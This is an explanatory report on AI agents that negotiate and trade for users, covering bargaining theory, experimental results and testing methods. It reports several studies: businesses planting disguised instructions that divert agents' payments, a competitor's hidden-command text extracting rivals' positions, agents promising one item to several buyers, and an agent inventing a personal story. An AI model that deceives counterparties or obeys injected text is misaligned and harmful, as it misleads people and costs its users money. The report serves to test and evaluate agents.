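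Having more traders is a cheaper way to reduce the losses. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results in which they fade as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 1992 design by the economist Preston McAfee that works out which pairs should trade, drops at most one barely worthwhile trade, and uses the excluded bids to set prices. Traders then do best by bidding honestly. A user whose agent can reach twenty sellers may thus gain more if it contacts all of them than if it haggles more cleverly with one.

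Other patterns of valuations can give much worse results than the $0 to $100 example. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) shows that the best feasible procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no procedure can guarantee a larger fraction. Simple procedures also have guarantees. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half when the median seller's limit is below the median buyer's. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (2025) proves that picking one side at random to make a single offer secures at least a quarter.

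### How closely language models follow the theory

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of language models with a bargaining equilibrium. A supplier and a retailer negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the supplier considers both equally likely. The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds and can send messages with them.

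Liang and Xu tested 16 conditions, combining the two levels of demand with two choices of who proposes first and four pairs of patience values, which they disclosed to both agents. Each model bargained against a copy of itself. They ran each condition 15 times for each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to settle, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. They still reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. When gains were discounted for delay using the patience values in the prompts, the models kept only 66%, compared with 96% in equilibrium. In deployment, a round between two programs takes seconds, so the loss would be large only if something slowed the rounds down, such as a manager who has to approve every offer.

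The models proposed contract terms close to the theoretical ideal when the retailer, who knew the demand, made the first offer. Retailers with high demand first proposed 77.8 units on average and those with low demand 41.6, compared with the ideal 80 and 40. When suppliers opened, they should in theory have made an offer that a high-demand retailer would accept and a low-demand one would counter, so that the response would reveal the demand. The models instead proposed about 60 units, the average of the two cases, and used later rounds to learn more. Poor contract terms accounted for nearly two-thirds of the lost gains, and failed deals for about a quarter.

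The more patient side got a larger share of the gains, as predicted, but the effect was smaller than expected. When the supplier was much more patient, the retailer should have received about 13% and got 40%. When the retailer was much more patient, it should have received 91% and got 71%. All nine models shifted these outcomes towards an even split. An agent that does this gives away part of the advantage of a user in a strong position.

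The choice of model mostly affected whether agents found good contracts and avoided bad ones. The strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gains, and the weakest group captured 91.0%. In the weakest group, 19.2% of deals lost money for one side, although the prompt told agents to refuse such deals. The strongest models made none, and GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. A deployer can guard against this error with ordinary software that calculates the profit before the agent accepts a deal.

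The retailers' average share of the gains varied by provider, from 40% with OpenAI's models to 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The 70% doesn't make Qwen the best choice for a buyer, because the Qwen retailers were negotiating with Qwen suppliers, which sold generously. When the providers' strongest models negotiated with each other, Gemini-3-Pro did best as a buyer, with 67%, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. These percentages will change as providers update their models, but anyone choosing an agent will still need to test it against other providers' models.

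Liang and Xu then varied the prompt in three ways:

- **Numbers only.** Without messages, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of gains captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The effect on the split depended on the model. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the retailer's share rose from 42% to 51%.
- **No mention of delay costs.** Negotiations grew from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, while the gains before any delay cost stayed about the same.
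- **A different patience from the principal's own.** When the principal's true patience was 0.9, telling the agent the truth worked best on average for all nine models as sellers. As buyers, five of the nine earned more if the prompt made them less patient than their principal.

The last result contradicts Rubinstein's formula, in which more patience always helps. One possible reason is that agents with a lower patience setting settled sooner. The experiment gave both sides the patience values as facts, but in a real market a counterparty would have no reason to believe them. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the retailer's share that the main design could explain, but the design explained only 15% of all the variation.

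### People, language models and a purpose-built program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a trading game, then gave language models and a custom program the same starting positions. Each of the three players in a game started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, while the other colours had private values between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, a player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse.

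The special program was a Bayesian agent, which keeps a list of the values the others might have and removes those that don't fit what they accept or refuse. In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

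People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models usually accepted. They also gave up chips early that they could have traded for more later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused. But they learned something about the others' values from each refusal and could take another turn without penalty.

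No group mixed people, models and programs, so the experiment doesn't show how they would trade with one another. Qian and colleagues suspect that tougher counterparts would exploit a generous language model. The Bayesian agent also had an unusual advantage, because its designers wrote it for this one game and knew how the values were drawn. The language models date from 2024, and extra prompting did little to improve them.

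### First offers as anchors

In Rubinstein's model, an absurdly high opening price only causes delay. But when people negotiate, the final price tends to move towards the first number mentioned, an effect called anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested for this effect in language models using 161 items from online classified ads. They told some sellers' agents to open above their target price and gave others no such instruction.

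Telling the seller's agent to start high raised the final price with all four models. In one example, a seller without this instruction opened at $2,550 for an apartment and settled at $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. Warning the buyer's agent about the tactic reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Models trained to reason at length were less affected, and a warned buyer using the reasoning model QwQ did as well on average as when the seller hadn't used the tactic.

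The experiment may not isolate a bias in the buyer, since a seller told to start high may also concede less later. Either way, the buyer's agent should set a target price from market data before it reads the seller's first offer. Its user also shouldn't judge the result by the satisfaction the agent reports. In 32 of 50 conversations that Takenami and colleagues examined, the buyer's agent reported higher satisfaction when the seller had anchored, although the prices were higher.

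Making the first offer can protect a buyer from being anchored by the seller's price, though the evidence is thin. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025), three Gemini models acted as buyers of a camera. They paid between $5 and $15 more on average when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520. When the buyer named a price first, two of the models paid less than after the $520 opening, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid about $10 more. Some smaller models can't hold a position. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes GPT-4o-mini buyers that made an offer and then a lower one.

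An ambitious opening offer works best when the agent has time to make concessions afterwards. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five models. As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually. It got both the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that conceded quickly did badly on both measures because they showed the seller how much they would pay. Ambitious openings are riskier with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, where a refusal ends the negotiation.

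Bergemann and colleagues also describe a way to keep the advantages of conversation without its ambiguity. Their agents could write anything in messages but could make or accept an offer only through a separate command, so a message like "I could probably do $65" would not count as an offer. A deployer who wants free conversation should require this separation.

### Telling a trusted intermediary the limit

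Sharing a reservation price with the counterparty is usually a mistake, but both agents could give theirs to a neutral intermediary, which would then decide whether the sale happens and at what price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof relies on such an intermediary. Whatever the rules of a negotiation, the intermediary could ask both sides for their reservation prices in confidence, work out what each would have done under those rules, and carry out the result. If the strategies they would have used in the negotiation were an equilibrium, neither side gains by lying to the intermediary.

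This is convenient because the agents no longer have to work out how far to shade their bids, but the theorem still applies. In the $0 to $100 example, the intermediary would have to follow the same rule as the sealed bids and approve a sale only if the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. With the bicycle limits of $60 and $80, it would have to reject the sale despite knowing that the trade would produce a $20 gain. If traders expected it to approve such sales anyway, buyers would start reporting lower limits and sellers higher ones, and the intermediary would no longer know the true gap.

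The intermediary must therefore be able to commit to refusing deals it knows are worthwhile. It also needs a rule that both sides can inspect and a way to prove that its software follows that rule. The refusal must also bind the two agents, because if they could keep haggling after a "no deal", each would take that into account when reporting its limit.

A broker's own interests also affect which trades happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how a broker would maximize its own profit if the traders could deal only through it. In the same example, it would allow a sale only if the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's by at least $50. The average total gain would fall to $8.33 per pair, and the broker would keep half of it. A platform that charges the same fee whether or not a sale goes through has less reason to block trades.

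A platform has to keep what it learns about a user's valuation confidential even after the deal is done. If it remembers that she would have paid $80, it could use this against her the next time she shops, or sell the information. A platform doesn't necessarily need to store much of this data to choose a good rule for setting prices. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (2026) studies brokers that know only one sample valuation from each side's distribution, and argues that platforms can support efficient trade without invasive data collection.

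A signed mandate can't replace honest reporting here, because the user could have signed a lower limit than she would accept. The intermediary can't check whether a report is honest, so it has to make honesty worthwhile. Its task is still narrower than that of the mediators in *CoopEval*, because it decides only whether a sale happens and at what price.

An agent that can't verify these things should send the intermediary a bid instead of its limit. With sealed bids, the buyer's agent would submit $61.67 and get the same result as if it had disclosed its $80 limit to an honest coordinator. The seller would learn less from a leaked bid than from a leaked limit, unless he knew the formula the agent used to set its bid below the limit.

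## Testing how well an agent bargains for its user

A user can't tell from one price whether her agent bargained well. In the bicycle sale, $65 was a good result for the buyer if the seller's limit was $60, but a poor one if he would have taken $40. To find out, a tester has to set both sides' limits, run the agent through many negotiations and compare the results with what was possible within those limits.

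### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example with the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain | The user's gain divided by the total gain, when there is a deal | At $65, the buyer gets $15 of the $20, or 75% |
| Missed deals | Share of negotiations that fail although a deal was possible | No sale, despite limits of $60 and $80 |
| Broken limits | Share of negotiations in which the agent agrees to a price beyond its user's limit | The buyer's agent agrees to $85 |
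| Fit with the user's wishes | Share of purchases that meet every requirement | She asked for a folding bicycle and this one doesn't fold |
| The user's own judgement | Her rating of the deal, if she doesn't know which agent made it | She likes the bicycle and thinks the price was fair |

Developers often report how many deals an agent closes, but this number alone doesn't measure how good the deals are for the user. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models against a simulated counterparty whose limits and rules the researchers had written. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the possible deals and got 52% of the gain available in them. GLM-5.1 closed only 95.1% but got 72% of the gain in the deals it closed. Multiplying the two figures gives about 52% for Doubao and 69% for GLM, so GLM earned more for its users despite closing fewer deals.

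A test should also include a simple program for comparison. In the same experiment, a program that moved 30% of the remaining distance towards its limit with each offer got 39% of the possible gain, while GPT-4o-mini got 19%. A firm that tested only language models might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was a weak bargainer without realising that one line of code would do better.

Where waiting is expensive, as in the negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, the tester should count rounds too.

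### Project Deal: the same goods, sold by different agents

Anthropic's Project Deal, the source of the bicycle sale, is a rare test with real people and goods. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to let agents trade their belongings. Each employee started with $100, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card after adding what the agent had earned and subtracting what it had spent.

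Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The answers became the instructions for that volunteer's agent. The agents then met in a channel on Slack, the messaging platform the company uses, where software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No one could step in once trading started.

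Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

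The parallel markets allowed price comparisons for the same object. An Opus agent sold the folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

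These differences are averages, so it's fairer to compare them with the average price of $20.05 than with the median of $12, which makes them look very large. Relative to the average price, a Haiku agent cost its user about 12% or 13% per deal. The effect of bargaining alone may be smaller, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising trading partners.

### Losses that users didn't notice

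Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 preferred those from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the ranking can't show that people are indifferent to the quality of their agent. The nearly identical fairness ratings are better evidence that they didn't notice the worse prices.

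They had an unusually good chance to notice, since the survey showed them the results from all four markets. One likely reason they didn't is that the agents had bought and sold different things in each market. Someone who got a book she wanted in one market and a bag of ping-pong balls in another would probably care more about that difference than about three dollars. An ordinary user sees only one result and has even less information for judging it. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) adds that recommendations that look good can discourage people from exploring other options, so they may miss a better price.

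A user's judgement is more useful for checking whether the agent bought the right thing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. That purchase could have received full marks on a test based on prices. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. The story didn't affect the price, but many users wouldn't want an agent to invent facts about them.

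Project Deal has limits as evidence. The participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI, they traded with colleagues, and they had little money at stake. One participant asked for an agent that wouldn't seem like "a haggler" because the buyers and sellers were coworkers. Seventeen of the 69 participants didn't finish the survey. Anthropic was also comparing its own products, and it didn't try to create a competitive or hostile market. Strangers with more to gain might exploit a weak agent more thoroughly than colleagues did.

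### Broken budgets, sales at a loss and endless haggling

Agents make other errors when purchases are larger and limits are tighter. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products, drawn at random from a set of electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated.

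The buyer's agent had one of five budgets: 20% above the retail price, the retail price itself, halfway between retail and wholesale, the wholesale cost, or 20% below wholesale. With the lowest budget, no valid deal existed, because at any agreed price the buyer's agent overspent, the seller's agent sold at a loss, or both.

- **Broken budgets.** Buyers' agents exceeded the budget in between 0.36% of negotiations (GPT-4o-mini) and 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B).
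- **Sales below cost.** Sellers' agents sold at a loss in between 0.31% of negotiations (o4-mini) and 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B). With the lowest budget, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B reached almost 18.5%.
- **Overpayment.** Four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the largest budget. The seller's agent would ask about the budget, the buyer's agent would reveal it despite instructions to avoid this, and the seller's agent would then quote a price close to it.
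- **Deadlock.** Some negotiations ran for all 30 rounds with neither a deal nor a refusal. This happened most with weaker buyers on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, because they kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price.

Models overspent only when their budget was below the retail price, so averages across all budgets understate the risk for users with less money. Qwen2.5-7B's average overspending rate of 11.76% across five budgets means a rate of nearly 20% across the three lower ones. A developer who tested it only with the two higher budgets would have found no violations.

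When buyers' agents had a generous budget, they tended to accept the first price within it. Their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. The user could reduce this loss by giving the agent a target price as well as a limit.

The seller's choice of model affected prices much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points across buyer models, compared with 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Zhu and colleagues didn't test why, but the seller's agent may have had more room to make concessions. Every negotiation started from a public retail price, and only the seller's agent knew how far the price could fall before the sale lost money. Weak sellers gave large discounts even to weak buyers, while strong sellers refused them to nearly everyone. In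 Project Deal, where used goods had no official retail price, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

The results also show why a tester should compare prices with the user's limit and not with the retail price. Two agents using DeepSeek-R1 agreed on an average discount of 6.11%, which rose to 17.35% when GPT-3.5 was the seller instead. One product in the set, a Toyota Camry, had a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The seller would make a profit of about $3,750 on it with the smaller discount and about $715 with the larger one, so a 12% drop in price would reduce the profit by 81%.

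### Choosing among many sellers

An agent that bargains well can still buy from the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for an order. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A typical customer wanted a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

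Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with this formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value of a suitable order is twice the average price of its items. If a dinner costs $15 on average, the right dinner is worth $30 to the customer, so buying it for $14 gives a utility of $16. If the agent instead pays $12 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating, the utility is −$12. The market's consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

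This scoring is harsh, since most people would get some pleasure from a good dinner indoors. But it penalises an error that price comparisons miss, and a tester could easily change the formula to give partial credit.

When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare fell in a more realistic version, where the agents had to write their own search queries and work through pages of ten results. The leading companies' models still did better than a shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about the seating.

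As the number of search results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft, whose researchers built the market, reports that welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 units to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more, but this didn't improve its results.

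One likely cause was a strong preference for the first offer to arrive. The models accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculated that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer does the customer no harm when all the offers are equally good, but if agents behave this way in general, a business gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices.

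They also let some businesses put misleading material in their descriptions, including invented awards, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business.

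No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. But *PriceBench* (2026), which measures what booking agents prefer, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only after the model passes a check for order effects. A deployer can run a similar check by giving the agent the same offers in every possible order. If the agent's choice changes with the order, it isn't really comparing the offers.

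### Whether newer models have fixed these errors

Models from 2026 seem much better at walking away from a bad deal. Zhang and colleagues included 600 negotiations in which no price would have suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 models made no deals in these, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. But GLM-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.6-Plus each made a forbidden move, such as an offer beyond their own limit, in 1.3% to 2.1% of all negotiations. The counterparty in the test didn't always accept those offers, but a real one might.

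Newer agents still have trouble keeping track of what they have promised. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 days of trading in second-hand markets with 100 agents each. It then put one of five recent models in control of 20 of the agents and simulated another week. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so the agents had to remember their own commitments.

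All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even though their ordinary instructions told them to be honest. They made 71 such attempts in total during the week, and 107 when Wang and colleagues added sales targets and deadlines. The agents also agreed to more deals under this pressure (1,921 compared with 1,457), so a firm that counted only deals would have considered it a success. A tester who examined each negotiation separately would also have missed the problem, because each promise could look reasonable on its own.

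### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

In Project Deal, users who asked for aggressive bargaining gained nothing measurable from it. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their initial asking prices were also about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was around $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

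A competition run by MIT researchers seems to show the opposite. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

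Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, which covered several issues, they also earned more points. A typical agent earned about 1,340 points, and an agent rated 75 for warmth would earn about 130 more than one rated 25. Warm agents earned more because fewer of their negotiations failed, though they earned slightly less in the deals they reached. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they reached, but the two sides together earned less.

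The two studies mostly agree when the only issue is the price. In the chair negotiations, neither warmth nor dominance had a significant effect on how much value an agent claimed. Nearly all the deals in Project Deal were also sales with only a price to settle. When there are several issues, a warm agent can trade one for another. For example, a tenant's agent that learns that the landlord cares most about a long lease can offer one in return for lower rent.

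The result from Project Deal is also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers more than the $2.45 they gained from having Opus.

The competitors at MIT also had days to test and rewrite their instructions, while Anthropic's volunteers made a remark in a short interview. Neither study assigned a style to people at random, so other differences between the instructions could explain some of the results. Asking an agent to prepare is probably more useful than asking it to be tough. The agent with the best overall score at MIT had detailed instructions to prepare before bargaining by working out its priorities, its walkaway price and what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81%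 of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for value claimed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a firm wants an agent to make 10,000 purchases a year and first tests it in 300 negotiations, in which it never breaks a limit. If the agent's true violation rate were p, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent trials would be (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p = 0.99%. The firm can therefore rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but a 1% rate would still mean about 100 violations a year.

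The upper limit on the violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials. The 600 clean negotiations in *TERMS-Bench* give an upper limit of 0.5%, or 50 bad deals in 10,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials without a violation. One violation in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation works only if the trials are independent. If the firm tests the agent on ten products, 30 times each, and the agent always handles a given product in the same way, the firm has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. The result is also unreliable if the firm keeps adjusting the agent and repeating the test until it passes. An agent with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the firm tries 14 such versions, the odds are about even that at least one will pass.

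Comparing the average performance of two agents takes fewer trials than ruling out a rare error. Vaccaro and colleagues found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winner 95% of the time. A reasonable plan for the firm would be:

1. Run 300 negotiations in which no acceptable price exists, each with a different product and set of limits. Any deal beyond the agent's limit is a failure.
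2. Run 200 negotiations in which a deal is possible, and give the same cases to a rival agent and a simple program. Compare the share of the gain and the missed deals.
3. Give the agent 100 shopping tasks with several offers in a random order. Check every purchase against the full list of requirements, and whether early offers win too often.
4. Let several negotiations over the same stock run at once, and count conflicting promises.
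5. Show users a sample of the results without naming the agent, and ask whether they would have wanted each purchase.

If the payment system enforces the spending limit through a mandate, an agent that agrees to exceed the limit in conversation can't complete the payment. The firm still needs the first test, because its agent may have promised a counterparty something it can't deliver. A mandate with a $500 limit also won't prevent an agent from paying $480 for something it could have bought for $400.

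### Counterparties who look for weaknesses

Even with independent trials, the 1% limit applies only if future counterparties behave like those in the test. People who can profit from an agent's errors will look for them. Suppose a certain phrase in an offer always makes the agent overpay, but only one counterparty in 500 would use it by chance. The agent has a 55% chance of completing 300 trials without encountering it. If more counterparties then learn the phrase and one in 20 uses it, the firm will make 500 bad deals in 10,000, five times the 100 implied by the 1% limit. Counterparties would probably save the phrase for the most expensive deals.

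This happened on a small scale in the MIT competition. The agent that claimed the most value used text that worked like a hidden command to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. Its designer worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Other agents rated their dealings with it among the worst in the competition, but such ratings would come too late to help a firm that had already signed a deal.

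A counterparty can also use ordinary conversation against an agent. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, all 13 models got a smaller share of the gain when the counterparty's messages gave genuine clues about its attitude, even though the clues should have helped them. The models conceded too much to friendly counterparties and handled pressure badly. Most did worst against the counterparty designed to bargain hard.

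The risk also depends on the instructions other agents get from their users. Wang and colleagues told some sellers' agents to exploit other traders, then counted the deals that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was missing or in worse condition than promised. The share of such deals rose from 14% to 55% with GPT-5.4, but only from 13% to 16% with GPT-5.5. A buyer's agent could therefore pass every test against one model and still face a very different risk when sellers switch to another.

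The firm should therefore pay people to attack the agent before it launches, reward them for each failure they find, and repeat the exercise whenever the model or its instructions change. It should report these results separately from the 300 ordinary trials, because averaging them together would hide the most important failures. A week without a successful attack doesn't give the firm a failure rate, since a more skilled or patient attacker might have succeeded. The firm should therefore also start with small purchases and compare the agent's prices with market prices as it goes. If the attackers missed a trick, the firm would then discover it before losing much money.

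## Making agreements between agents hold

An agent can pass all these tests and still leave its user with nothing if the other side doesn't deliver. In the dilemma between the bicycle's buyer and seller, cheating raises a party's payoff by 1, from 2 to 3 if the other side is honest and from 0 to 1 if it isn't. To make the deal hold, the parties need a device that lowers a cheater's payoff by more than 1 or removes the chance to cheat.

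| Device | What someone must observe | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealing | What the counterparty did last time | The injured party, by ending the relationship | The end is in sight, or one deal is worth more than the relationship |
| Reputation | What the counterparty did to others | Its future partners | Cheats change their names, and partners misread the record |
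| Deposit or escrow | Whether the goods arrived as promised | Whoever holds the money | The holder is dishonest or can't settle a dispute |
| Side-payment contract | What each side did | A court, platform or program that can move money | One side cheats in a way the contract doesn't cover, or can't pay |
| Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator, by acting for them | Too few parties delegate, or the mediator breaks its own rules |
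| Programs that condition on each other | The other side's program, and proof that it is the one running | Each program, by refusing to cooperate | A program mistakes an honest counterparty for a cheat, or the reverse |

### Future business as a guarantee

Suppose that after each deal there is an 80% chance of another, so two parties can expect five deals in total. If both are always honest, each earns 2 per deal, or 10 on average. A party that cheats in the first deal earns 3, then 1 in each later deal because its counterparty stops cooperating, which averages 7 in total. If the chance of another deal is only 50%, honesty and cheating both yield 4 on average. With these payoffs, the prospect of future business deters cheating only if another deal is more likely than not.

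The parties also must not know which deal will be the last. If they know, both will cheat in that deal, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Growing stakes cause a similar problem. As *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) points out, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A seller that has delivered fifty phone cases may still disappear with the payment for fifty laptops.

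Reputation helps agreements hold between agents that haven't dealt with each other before, but someone has to interpret each agent's record. If a seller once refused to ship to a known cheat, its record shows a broken deal, and a buyer who doesn't check the reason will avoid an honest seller. Checking means examining the cheat's history too, and perhaps the histories of the cheat's partners. An agent with a bad record can also easily start again under a new name, unless the marketplace ties each agent to a verified person or firm.

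### Deposits, escrow and smart contracts

Escrow removes most of the opportunity to cheat. The buyer sends her $65 to a third party, which confirms to the seller that it has the money. The seller then ships the bicycle, and the third party pays him when it arrives. If he never ships, she gets her money back. This prevents the buyer from taking the bicycle without paying, and the seller has to ship something to get the money.

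He could still ship a broken bicycle, and she could falsely claim that it arrived broken. An escrow service can give her two days to inspect it, but if she sends a photo of a bent wheel and he insists the wheel was straight, the service needs someone to decide who is right.

A deposit is money that a party loses if it cheats. If the buyer paid in advance, the seller could keep a bicycle worth $60 to him by not shipping it, so his deposit would have to exceed $60. That is almost the full price, and many sellers wouldn't want to tie up so much money for each item. Holding the buyer's payment is cheaper because she has to part with that money anyway.

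A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out when a coded condition is met, usually on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The parties don't have to trust an escrow company with the money. But the program can't directly check whether a physical item such as a bicycle has been delivered, so it relies on a carrier's tracking data or some other report, and a false report triggers the payment just as a true one would. Smart contracts work better for digital goods, where software can check the delivery directly.

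Automatic enforcement also locks in the drafters' mistakes. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), language models shared a simulated fishery and agreed on rules for it. A coding agent turned each agreement into Python code that enforced it. The models often set the catch limit far below what the fish stock could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. Enforced contracts didn't raise the total catch compared with having no contract, and they lowered it when the fish regrew at a steady rate.

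### How large a penalty has to be

A side-payment contract lets both parties act freely but changes what they earn. Suppose the buyer and the seller agree that whoever defects pays the other 2. The payoffs, with the buyer's first, become:

| | Seller ships | Seller keeps the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, because the defector hands over 2. If both defect, the two payments cancel out and each still gets 1. The buyer therefore gets 2 by paying and 1 by withholding, whatever the seller does. The same is true for the seller, so cooperation is now the best choice for both.

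A smaller payment would also work. Call it p:

1. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − p. Cooperating is better if p is greater than 1.
2. Against a defector, cooperating yields p and defecting yields 1. Cooperating is again better if p is greater than 1.

A party gains 1 by cheating, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter cheating if the defector always pays. If the injured party can collect only some of the time, the penalty multiplied by the chance of collecting it must exceed 1. A penalty of 2, for example, must be collected more than half the time. If collecting the penalty costs more than the penalty is worth, nobody will try, which is why few people would sue over a $65 bicycle.

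Both sides must also accept the contract before it takes effect. According to Tewolde and colleagues, earlier theoretical work shows that the dilemma remains if each party can only promise payments on its own. Later designs therefore add payments in small steps or require everyone's agreement.

Side payments can also make deals possible where one party would otherwise have no reason to take part. Suppose a supplier can either do a job that is worth 10 to its customer and nothing to itself, or spend the time on something that earns it 1. Without payment, it will refuse the job. If the customer commits to paying 5, the supplier accepts and each gets 5.

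### How a mediator solves the same dilemma

A mediator can produce the honest exchange without penalties. The buyer and the seller can each act for themselves or hand their decision to the mediator, which follows a published rule. It cooperates for both if both delegate, but if only one does, it defects for that one.

| | Seller delegates | Seller ships | Seller keeps the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
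| **Buyer delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Buyer pays** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

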